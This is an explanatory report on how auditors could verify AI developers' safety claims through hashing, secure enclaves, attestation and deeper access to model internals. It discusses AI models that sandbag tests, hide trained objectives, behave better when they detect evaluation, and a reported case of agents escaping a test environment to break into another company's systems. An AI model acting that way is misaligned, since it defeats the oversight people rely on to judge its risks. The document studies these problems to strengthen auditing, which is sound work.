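# Can verifiable computation make AI developers' safety claims credible to outside auditors?

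## What would an auditor have to check before believing a safety claim?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build AI models at or near the limit of current capability. When they release a model, they usually publish a safety report with results from tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Customers, insurers, investors and regulators act on these reports, and most of them cannot check the contents. An independent auditor could check on their behalf, but only with enough access to the model. Verifiable computation is any method that lets one party check that another ran a stated program on stated inputs, without trusting its word. It might give auditors the access they need without either side giving up its secrets.

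A typical safety claim is "our model scored below the danger threshold on a test of biological knowledge". Developers set these thresholds themselves. Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels" are levels of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes protective measures. OpenAI has a High level and a more severe Critical level. It reported that the biological and chemical results of GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for life-science research, reached High but stayed below Critical.

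A claim like that sounds like a single fact. It is really a chain of five, and an auditor would have to check every link:

1. The model: which set of weights took the test? (Weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. Whoever copies them has the model.)
2. The test: which questions did the model get, and under what settings?
3. The report: is the published score the score that came out?
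4. The meaning: does a low score on this test show that the danger is low?
5. The deployment: is the model that people now use the one that took the test?

### How the links hold today

SecureBio, an independent organisation that tests models for biological risk, had access to several checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026. The results in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* come from a checkpoint that "was stated to be the representative launch candidate". This wording is suitably careful, since SecureBio could query the model but had to rely on OpenAI to tell it which weights were running.

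An auditor would also have to check how the test was scored, because the scoring rules can change the result substantially. When SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it compared the scores with those of older models on a set of questions about dangerous human pathogens. Anthropic's Opus 4 had refused to answer over 90% of the questions but outscored GPT-5.5 on the few it answered. Opus 4 therefore scores very low if refusals count as wrong answers, but looks like one of the most knowledgeable models on the list if they are left out. A developer could truthfully say that a model is "below the threshold" under one rule but not under the other.

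A developer's report can be wrong without bad faith. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of health questions, 19 days later because it had misconfigured the evaluation. Selective reporting is harder to spot than error. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a frontier lab tried 27 private variants of a model on a public leaderboard and published the top scorer. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a developer would be tempted to publish the lowest scorer instead. Outsiders can compare a report with a checklist, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) did with three developers' reports. But a checklist shows what a developer has disclosed, and a complete report can still be false. *The Evaluation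 Differential* (2026) lists what to record to guard against silent updates and selective reporting: the model version, the date of access, the sampling settings, the tools available to the model, the number of queries allowed and any excluded cases.

An auditor would also have to check what the score means. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) found that a poor result on the existing biology tests is a good sign that a model adds little risk. A good result is highly ambiguous, since answering hard questions about viruses is not the same as making one. The low score claimed in the example is therefore the more informative result, but developers of leading models can rarely claim it any more. GPT-5.6 Sol beat every human expert on each of SecureBio's four knowledge tests, and OpenAI treats the model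 as High in biology (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). Developers can still claim that such a model is below some more severe level, but a knowledge test is weaker evidence for that.

A low test score also has to reflect how the model would perform in real use. Suppose a model scores P<sub>T</sub> in the test and would score P<sub>D</sub> in use, with a difference ED = P<sub>T</sub> − P<sub>D</sub>. According to *The Evaluation Differential*, a claim that the model scores below a threshold τ is false in use when ED < P<sub>T</sub> − τ. If the threshold is 50% and the test score is 40%, the claim holds only if the model would score no more than ten percentage points higher in use. Deliberate underperformance on the test, called sandbagging, could make the gap larger than that.

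Finally, an auditor has to check that the test results still apply to the model in use, which becomes less certain over time. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 checkpoints for eight days, with OpenAI's content filters switched off, so it drew no clear conclusion about how reliably the released product would refuse dangerous requests. Developers also keep changing models after launch. OpenAI warns readers of the Astra card that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) think that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. The company that serves a model may also be different from the one that trained it, and in *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) lists a deployer who lies about which model is running among the threats that any checking scheme has to deal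 with.

Four of the five links are matters of record that a computer can in principle settle: which file, which questions, which output, and which file again. The link from score to danger is different because it depends on biology and on judgement about how people cause harm. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that narrow properties of a system are easier to verify than general ones, but that society tends to care about the general ones.

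### The access dilemma

The obvious way to check the matters of record is to give the auditor the weights to test on a private machine. Evaluators do this with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Frontier developers have strong reasons to refuse, because a leaked copy would give competitors the product of an enormous investment and give criminals a model whose safeguards they could remove. OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints even for work inside the company. In November 2026, Trask and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had ever received a readable copy of frontier weights so that a benchmark could stay secret.

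Instead, the evaluator sends the questions through the developer's API, the interface by which customers' software reaches the model. This shifts the risk to the evaluator, because every question reaches the developer's servers in plain text. If questions find their way into training data, a later model may have memorised the answers, which would make the test useless. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of such leakage in roughly half of 31 models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds that a developer who knew the questions in tests of dangerous capabilities could train the model to do badly on only those questions. Some questions about pathogens or cyberattacks are also hazardous in themselves.

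Evaluators take what precautions they can. SecureBio keeps a private set of tasks and compares models' scores on it with their scores on the rest, since a gap would suggest a leak. It also plants canary strings, which are distinctive bits of text that help to trace leaked questions. It gives developers only summary scores, so that they cannot work out which tasks to train on, and its terms forbid them to train on any part of its tests. These precautions are sensible, but none of them can stop a developer from keeping questions that its own servers have received.

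Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) formalized the standoff between model owners and evaluators in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. P<sub>M</sub> is the information the model's owner wants to keep private, and R<sub>E</sub> is the information the evaluator requires. Likewise, P<sub>E</sub> is what the evaluator wants to keep private, and R<sub>M</sub> is what the owner requires. If P<sub>M</sub> and R<sub>E</sub> overlap, there is a privacy problem, because the evaluator needs something the owner wants to hide. If P<sub>E</sub> and R<sub>M</sub> also overlap, the problem is mutual.

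In practice, what each side needs conflicts with what the other wants to keep private. The evaluator wants to know the exact model version, try a copy without safeguards and, for some methods, look at the model's internals, all of which the owner wants to keep private. The owner wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed bounds and handling secrets safely, but the easiest way to get it is to watch the evaluator work, which reveals the evaluator's questions.

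Bucknall and colleagues complain that almost all earlier work addressed the model owner's needs rather than the evaluator's. Developers take part in outside testing voluntarily and can walk away from terms they dislike, so evaluators have little bargaining power. Some developers offer customers "zero data retention", a promise not to store what passes through the API, but an evaluator may be unable to verify it. Several proposed cryptographic schemes even assumed that the owner would see the whole audit. To show what a well-informed test subject can do, Bucknall and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose cars used software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as steering-wheel position, speed and air pressure. An AI developer could cheat more simply, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout. It could present one version to the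 evaluator and sell another.

Bucknall and colleagues address two objections to keeping tests secret from developers. The first is that secret tests escape scrutiny, so nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from a sloppy one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could inspect the methods in confidence. The second is that developers know their models best and can help. After an early outside audit, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour had it known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more information about the model than show developers the test, and accept that evaluators will sometimes rediscover what the developer already knew. SecureBio's work on GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that evaluators can accept some help and remain independent. OpenAI offered advice on drawing out the model's full abilities,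 and SecureBio kept control of the method.

Even so, "necessary" in the paper's title is probably too strong. SecureBio used no cryptographic protection when it found that OpenAI's model achieved record scores and a way past certain DNA-synthesis screening systems. Those findings are credible because OpenAI had little reason to make its model look more dangerous than it was. Reassuring results do need protection, because when a developer wants a low score and could have seen the questions or chosen the model version, an outsider has no good way to tell a safe model from one prepared for the test.

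### Committing to a model without showing it

The simplest tool for this is the hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 64 characters. Its string for the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while its string for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its string, or to construct two different files with the same string. Finding two such files by brute force would take about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, a number with 39 digits.

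Suppose a developer finishes training a model on March 1, hashes the weights file with SHA-256 and publishes the resulting 64 characters. The published hash is a commitment, which keeps the weights secret but prevents the developer from changing them unnoticed. When an auditor tests a model in April, a fresh hash of the file on the test machine should match the published one, and so should a hash of the file that serves customers in June. If the developer has retrained the model or changed even one weight in between, the hashes will differ.

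An evaluator can commit to a file of questions in the same way before the test, so that neither side can later swap in easier questions. Short or guessable files need random text added before they are hashed. Otherwise, anyone could hash every possible value and see which one matched. A whole-number percentage score, for example, has only 101 possible values.

Publishing a model's hash commits the developer to a particular file but doesn't show that this file is the one running. A developer could publish the hash of a cautious model and use a different model to answer the auditor. If the developer also computes the later hash used for comparison, the auditor has to take its word that the two models match. Two other methods address this problem.

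Hardware attestation relies on processors that can isolate and encrypt a running program, so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter it. The chip signs a hash of the program with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, and an auditor can check the signature from anywhere.

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that someone carried out a computation correctly, without revealing anything else about the secret inputs. A developer could use one to prove that the weights behind a published hash gave a particular set of answers, and the auditor would not have to trust a chip maker.

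### Where the idea came from

The tools are older than their use on AI companies. The case for that use took shape at a workshop in April 2019 and in a report a year later, in which Brundage and colleagues complained that outsiders could not hold AI companies to the ethics principles they had adopted. They argued that people trust aircraft because of the laws, institutions and technology behind airline safety, not because of manufacturers' publicity. They wanted developers to make "verifiable claims", statements precise enough to be false and open to evidence. Their ten recommendations included outside auditing and secure hardware for machine learning. At the time, secure enclaves (the isolated environments that attestation depends on) existed only on general-purpose hardware. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, now offers one.

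The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI* covers how rival states might check claims about each other's AI without exposing secrets, and so lower the risk of an arms race. The board, a group of independent scientists, thought existing chips already made some checks of this kind possible. Both sides would agree on code that each can review, run it on a model and a set of questions that neither shows the other, and learn only the result. The board warned that this secrecy would probably not withstand every state-level attacker. Expert views on hardware-based verification good enough for use between states ranged from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

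## How much more can an auditor learn from a model's internals than from its outputs?

Evaluators such as SecureBio mostly see what a model writes. To produce each word, a large model computes millions of intermediate numbers, some of which may show things the text does not, such as whether the model has detected that it is being tested. Developers guard these internals closely, so an auditor who asks for them should be able to explain how they would help. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, internals sometimes revealed what outputs could not, but auditors who had access to them often failed to use them well.

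### The ladder of access

The lowest level of access is black-box access, in which the auditor sends inputs and sees only the outputs. This is enough to run a set of questions or try to talk the model out of its refusals. A developer can make this access much more useful by switching off its content filters, supplying a "helpful-only" version that was not trained to refuse, or showing the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), outside evaluators of OpenAI's GPT-5 could have the filters switched off and use a version without safety training, for up to three weeks. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, which both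 test frontier models, had only less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The next level of access adds probabilities to the outputs. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. With these probabilities, an auditor can distinguish a model that nearly gave a dangerous answer from one that gave such an answer almost no probability, and needs fewer repeated runs to get a stable measurement. However, the auditor could also use them to work out the model's size and architecture, which is a risk for the developer.

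Fine-tuning means training the model a little further on examples the auditor chooses. It can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. A developer can offer fine-tuning through an API without handing over the weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5.

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes layer by layer. An auditor can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a pattern such as lying in the activations. The auditor can also change the activations during a run, which is called steering, and see how the answers change. Gradients measure how the output would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly, so the auditor can use them to search for inputs that break the safeguards instead of guessing.

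Full access to the weights lets the auditor do all this on a private machine, with nobody watching or restricting the methods, but it adds little analytical power. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) lists 15 things an auditor might want to do. Permission to run any computation on the model is enough for ten of them, which is why secure enclaves look promising for this work. Four more depend on information from outside the model, such as source code or training data. Only one, copying the model, requires having the weights file.

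An auditor with access to training data, records and staff can learn things that no amount of testing would reveal. The auditor can trace a fault to the data that caused it, read internal test results that the developer never published, and ask why the company skipped a test. The journalist Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks auditors need access to people above all, and that a million documents are as useless as none.

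A developer can grant the higher kinds of access without the lower ones. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers then spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the investigators had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

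The terms for levels of access are not yet settled. "White-box" usually means access to everything inside the model and "grey-box" means something between that and access to outputs alone, but people disagree about which term covers access to activations. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that developers, evaluators and policymakers agree on one set of terms.

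### The argument for looking inside

In January 2024, outside audits of the leading models were almost entirely black-box. Casper and colleagues gave three main reasons that month for disagreeing with Google's 2021 claim to the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs.

Their most basic objection to black-box audits was that a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but not that none does. Their example was sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's views. An auditor with black-box access can only try many conversations and look for pandering, while one with access to the model's activations can test whether a classifier can tell from them if the user is conservative or liberal. If it can't, the model probably has no basis for treating the two differently, and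 that result is much better evidence against pandering than many transcripts in which none appears.

They also argued that access to a model's internals makes the search for failures more efficient. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients to build an attack on an open-weight model and then trying it on the closed one. Finally, fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples could almost entirely undo a model's safety training, so an auditor who couldn't fine-tune the model would miss what a thief with the weights could do.

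*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access because the results reflect how a system behaves in practice, the method works on any kind of model, and it exposes fewer of the developer's secrets than access to internals does. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum an audit needs, which is compatible with Casper and colleagues' claim that such access is not sufficient.

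The 2024 argument rests mostly on which techniques each kind of access permits. This is a weakness because an auditor also needs to know how often those techniques lead to a better verdict. To find out, researchers have been planting secrets in models and asking auditors to uncover them.

### Auditing games

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from its grading system in ways its makers did not intend, and to conceal that aim. Four teams that did not know the aim then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them discovered it. According to Goyal and colleagues, the successful teams had access to the weights and training data, while the team that failed was limited to an API. This result is weak evidence for the value of white-box access, although auditors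 often cite it in support. Only one team worked without the internals, and the training data may have helped the successful teams more than the weights did.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with Anthropic and FAR.AI, a research non-profit. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. They trained two of them to sandbag by imitating a much weaker model on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but two of those had quirks meant to arouse suspicion, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

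A blue team of similar size, which had the weights from the start, had to identify which models were sandbagging. In the first phase it spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and probing activations for signs of deception, and it classified one model out of five correctly. It suspected all three honest models and said it was confident that only "Cedar", a sandbagger, was fit for release. In the second phase, with up to 80 more person-hours and permission to fine-tune, it classified two correctly, one fewer than if it had called every model honest.

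The probes were right about Cedar. Its deception scores were high across many tests, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. But double negatives also set off the probes, which produced false alarms on other models, and the blue team didn't trust the method enough to act on it. Fine-tuning changed the team's mind about Cedar. Training the model on one correct answer sharply raised its test scores on test after test. The team ran out of time to fine-tune the other sandbagger, "Oak", but doing so would have exposed it. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score on its one sabotaged test rose by about 35 percentage points. Fine-tuning gave false alarms too, since one honest model gained ten points on a science test.

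The blue team's task was easier than a real audit in one way, because the red team could not train its models to fool probes, as a dishonest developer could. It was harder in another, because the red team built the underperformance in directly, so there was no scheming in the chain of thought to catch. The game also had only ten models, five of them from an easier practice round, and one blue team, which is too few to estimate a detection rate.

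Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, so that they could run many more audits. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

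The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which did not use internals, raised this to 58.0%. It had a second AI model write many varied openings, which the model under audit continued as raw text, outside the usual chat format, where it was more likely to reveal its faults. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by between three and four points on models with tougher training against confession. One tool that steered models towards honesty cut the overall rate to 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, which gave the agent false leads.

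This result counts against the view that internals are always better, but it has two limits. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small model even at the time of the test, and a stronger one might learn more from the same activations. The method that worked best also requires making the model continue raw text, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow, so an auditor would still have to negotiate for access.

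### Where internals help and where they don't

Several results from late 2026 help explain why the experiments disagree. If the behaviour shows up in the outputs, a careful auditor can usually find it there. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, studied models that an attacker had poisoned with a few bad training examples so that they inserted chosen content whenever they did one task. The auditor had to pick out that task from 141 candidates. Comparing the model's output probabilities before and after the poisoned training worked well across a range of attacks, and comparing its activations worked no better. In a much simpler setting, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, found that GPT-6 Astra described two small medical neural networks about as accurately through queries alone as with their weights.

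Goyal and colleagues compared three audit tasks, varying how much of the model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large a probe it could train. Extra access barely helped the auditor measure whether a simple classifier treats two groups differently, because the answer is just the difference between the classifier's average outputs for the two groups.

Their second task was to catch a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the classifier's yes-or-no prediction did no better than chance, however many queries they made. They did better when they saw more layers, because a consistent set of activations is harder to fake than a single answer. The classifiers were tiny, with five inputs, so the reasoning might apply to frontier models, but the numbers won't.

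The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). With 3,000 example transcripts but no activations, the average AUROC was 0.90. With 100 transcripts and activations from only the layer nearest the output, it was 0.92. With all 3,000 transcripts and that layer's activations, it was 0.98, and each further layer added 0.01 or less.

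The probes had mostly learned to recognise one kind of lie, because they were trained on models instructed to deceive. With full access and the most data, they scored 0.99 on lies of that kind but only 0.67 on others, such as a model falsely denying that it knows something dangerous. For two of the models, the probes did no better than chance on one type of lie. An auditor looking for deception that nobody planted would face the same problem, because they would have no examples of it to train probes on.

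The best argument for giving auditors access to internals is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. When the researchers deleted remarks about being tested from the model's chain of thought, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An auditor who can only send prompts and read replies can't run this experiment.

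A model's outputs do not always show when it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model wrote that it might be in a test 0.8% of the time, while tools that read its activations found signs of the same suspicion 6.5% of the time. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the non-profit lab Transluce, told Krywko that models behave slightly differently depending on whom they think they are talking to, and that newer ones no longer mention this in their reasoning.

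Apollo Research sells evaluations, so it has an interest in wider access, but the argument is good. If a model behaves well because it has recognized the test, its outputs will look fine, and collecting more of them won't help. The 6.5% figure is less reliable than it looks, because nobody deliberately induced the model's suspicion that it was being tested, so there is no known answer to check the tools against.

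### The four AI Assurance Levels

How much access an auditor should demand also depends on what the auditor is willing to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues built the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) around this idea in January 2026, to grade how much confidence an audit of a whole company deserves, from limited to very high.

| Level | Length | Main access | What the auditor still assumes | Rough cost | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
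|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs and probabilities from several versions, filters on or off, some documents | The company's statements are true | $300,000–600,000 | Available |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some internals, sample logs, internal safety documents, staff interviews | The samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
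| AAL-3, high | Several years | Internals of all models, training data, continuous monitoring, any staff or records | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus hardware attestation, tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Nobody has an unknown way to evade the checks or break the cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

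At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of API testing turned up no sign that the model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that outsiders repeated the company's own tests and got the same results. Neither level would reliably catch fraud, because a company that had trained a second, undisclosed model could pass both. AAL-3 should catch most concealment, and AAL-4 should hold up even against a company or country determined to cheat.

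By January 2026 the best outside assessments had reached AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues called AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, partly because the necessary tools did not exist in usable form. At AAL-3 the auditor must rule out secret training runs by accounting for all the company's computing power, which nobody yet knew how to do well. AAL-4 also requires attestation across the company's hardware, formally verified software and the destruction of sample chips to look for tampering. The only trials Brundage and colleagues could cite of testing that protects both sides' secrets had used small systems that were not in production.

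The organisational obstacles are just as large, and better cryptography would not solve them. An AAL-3 auditor needs the right to examine any decision in the company for years, with funding from outside the company. No developer had agreed to similar terms.

### When is deep access worth having?

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, is more cautious. Its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) makes access depend on the purpose of the assessment. An outsider confirming a developer's results may need documents on how the developer ran its tests and access to the model to repeat them. An outsider applying independent methods needs more time with the model, though a representative version and existing documentation may be enough. A version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful". In every case, the Forum wants assessors to get only the minimum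 information necessary and developers to protect weights and training data. It thinks outside assessment is most valuable when a model is near or past a threshold for dangerous capability, and that a limited check may do for models well below one.

This is reasonable, because the experiments show that outputs are often enough and every extra form of access brings some risk of leaks. Charnock and colleagues also suggest matching access to the stakes, with black-box access for minor updates and white-box access when a model is a step change in capability or the decision to release it depends on the test results.

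The Forum's rule depends on how close a model is to a threshold, which the developer usually decides using its own tests. If the model is sandbagging or the tests are poor, the model will appear to be safely far from the threshold, and the outsider will get the lightest check when a deeper one is needed. Apollo Research would therefore give evaluators activations by default wherever they can reasonably suspect sandbagging or awareness of the test, even if the model rarely mentions being tested.

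### Better access or better tools?

Much of the gain that people attribute to access depends on the tools. In the experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues, the agent could make models continue raw text, with or without a second model to write the openings. Access was the same in both cases. The agent did no better than with ordinary chat until it had the second model, which raised its success rate by more than 20 percentage points, a larger gain than any step up in access produced.

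Access to a model's internals could help the auditing agent find hidden behaviours, but the agent didn't always use what it learned. On one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in only one of 16 runs by chatting with the model. It found the bias in eight runs with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable concepts, and in 14 with an "activation oracle", a model trained to describe activations in plain language. On another model, which had a hidden behaviour of faking solutions to coding tests, the sparse autoencoder picked out concepts related to the format of programming problems. This was a strong clue to the behaviour, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles.

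Results like these are a lower bound on what an auditor can learn from internals. Goyal and colleagues say this about their own figures, because a better probe might extract more from the same layer. But a relying party can act only on what existing tools find. For now, an auditor with limited bargaining power would do well to ask for fine-tuning and the activations of one or two layers before asking for the weights. Fine-tuning was the most effective method in the sandbagging game, and it doesn't require interpreting the model's internals.

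Developers have also built some of these tools for their own models. Anthropic, for example, can suppress the internal signals associated with a model's awareness of being tested. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to get an equivalent tool whenever a developer's own safety tests rely on one. Without it, an auditor could have full access to a model's activations and still have little to report.

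## How can a test be run when neither side will show its secrets?

If a developer won't release its model's weights and an auditor won't release the test questions, they need to run the test somewhere neither can look. A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), hides a running program even from the machine's owner. Both sides send in their secrets encrypted, and only the result comes out.

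### How an outsider checks an enclave

The auditor may be on another continent and needs some way to tell a real enclave from an ordinary computer posing as one. Remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a hash of the running software, provides it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a guide to running AI models in enclaves, describes the parts of the process. In order, they are:

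1. Boot. The machine's owner starts the enclave from a software image, which contains an operating system and the program that will run the test. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory and switches off debugging tools.
2. Measurement. The hardware hashes the software as it loads. Changing one line of the program would change the hash.
3. Signature. The program creates a fresh pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which stays in the enclave, can decrypt it. The hardware then signs the measurement and the public key together, using a secret key that nobody should be able to extract from it.
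4. Check. The outsider verifies the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the measurement with the hash of software they have already inspected.
5. Key exchange. The outsider picks a new key for the session and encrypts it with the enclave's public key, so that only the enclave can recover it.
6. Upload. The outsider encrypts the weights or the questions with the session key and sends them. The machine's owner handles the file but can't open it.

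The hardware has to sign the public key along with the measurement. Otherwise the machine's owner could send a genuine measurement with their own key and read anything encrypted with it.

The check in step 4 is useful only if the outsider knows what the software does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to read the enclave's source code. They also warn that the compiled program may not match the source, since whoever compiles it could add a few lines that leak the other side's data. The best remedy is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the source separately and gets exactly the same file.

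Weights are too large to put in the boot image. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models in enclaves, solves this with a hash tree. Its software cuts the weights file into blocks, hashes each block, and hashes the hashes together until one is left. That last hash goes into the start-up settings that the hardware measures. Whenever the enclave reads a block from disk, it checks it against the tree, and a single wrong bit causes an error. The measurement can therefore commit the enclave to terabytes of weights before it has loaded any of them.

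### The Attestable Audits protocol

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) turned these steps into a protocol for safety tests. The auditor first agrees on the test code and questions with a regulator. After each side checks the enclave's attestation, the developer uploads its secret weights and the auditor uploads its secret code and questions.

The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area that stops either side's files from interfering with the rest of the system. The code produces one aggregated result, such as a percentage score. The hardware then signs a statement that ties this result to the hashes of the weights, the test code and the questions, and to the measurement of the enclave's own software. This stops the developer from attaching the score to another model afterwards and the auditor from claiming to have asked harder questions.

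The enclave publishes the signed statement in a transparency log, a public record that anyone can add to but nobody can remove entries from without detection. The enclave image and its build scripts are also public, so a sceptic can rebuild the software and compare hashes. The log holds only hashes of the weights and the questions, so it reveals neither.

Customers can later use the log to check that they are getting the audited model. When the developer loads a model into an enclave to serve the public, the enclave fetches the audit from the log, hashes the weights and stops if the hash doesn't match the audited one. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links the prompt, the reply, the model and its audit result. A customer who receives a dangerous answer could use this statement to show a regulator that the audited model gave it. This requires the developer to serve its customers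 from enclaves, which is a far bigger commitment than running one test in them. It is possible, though. According to Tinfoil's *Security and Privacy FAQ*, the company's software compares the attestation with public logs each time a customer connects.

In their protocol, Schnabl and colleagues assume an attacker who can intercept or forge messages, but they leave out one who blocks them. A developer that controlled the machine and expected a bad score could cut the connection before the enclave published the result. The enclave publishes an opening attestation before either side uploads its files, so the log might show that an audit began and never finished, but it wouldn't show which model was being tested.

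Everyone also has to trust the company that made the enclave, which in the prototype was Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that readers can choose whose signature to believe. But this puts the secrets in several places, and one broken enclave is enough to leak them.

### What the prototype cost

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, in an Amazon enclave without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues gave the model 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies. They then repeated the tests outside the enclave.

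| Set-up | Rent per hour | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | $0.38 | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Four processor cores, no enclave | $0.19 | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU, no enclave | $0.89 | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave multiplied the cost by about 2.2 (5.80 ÷ 2.61). Most of the increase came from renting a machine twice as large, because the enclave can't use all of the machine's cores. Encryption added little, since the model ran only 10% slower. Using a processor instead of a GPU multiplied the cost by another 22 (2.61 ÷ 0.12), making the enclave about 48 times as expensive as the GPU overall. The paper's introduction and conclusion give the enclave's cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but in the paper's results that is the ratio for the processor without an enclave.

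Time is a bigger problem than money. At 1.84 tokens a second, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours, compared with eight minutes on the GPU. A test with 1,000 questions and 1,000 tokens per answer would cost only $58 but would run for more than six days. Those figures are for a model with 8 billion parameters, and the largest models have hundreds of times as many.

The enclave was also short of memory, so Schnabl and colleagues had to compress the model from 16 bits per weight to 4. The compressed model scored 51.4% on the knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full model on the GPU. They attributed the difference to the compression and a shorter context (the amount of text the model can take in at once). A gap of that size could be serious in a test for dangerous capabilities, because the compressed copy might score below the threshold even if the model on sale would exceed it. The protocol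 lets an enclave do the compressing and sign a statement linking the two models' hashes, which proves where the copy came from but not that it is equally capable.

### Can a confidential GPU hold a frontier model?

Confidential GPUs extend the enclave to the AI chip, which removes most of that overhead. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with such chips to have an overhead as low as fivefold. Overheads measured in 2026 are much lower, although they vary widely.

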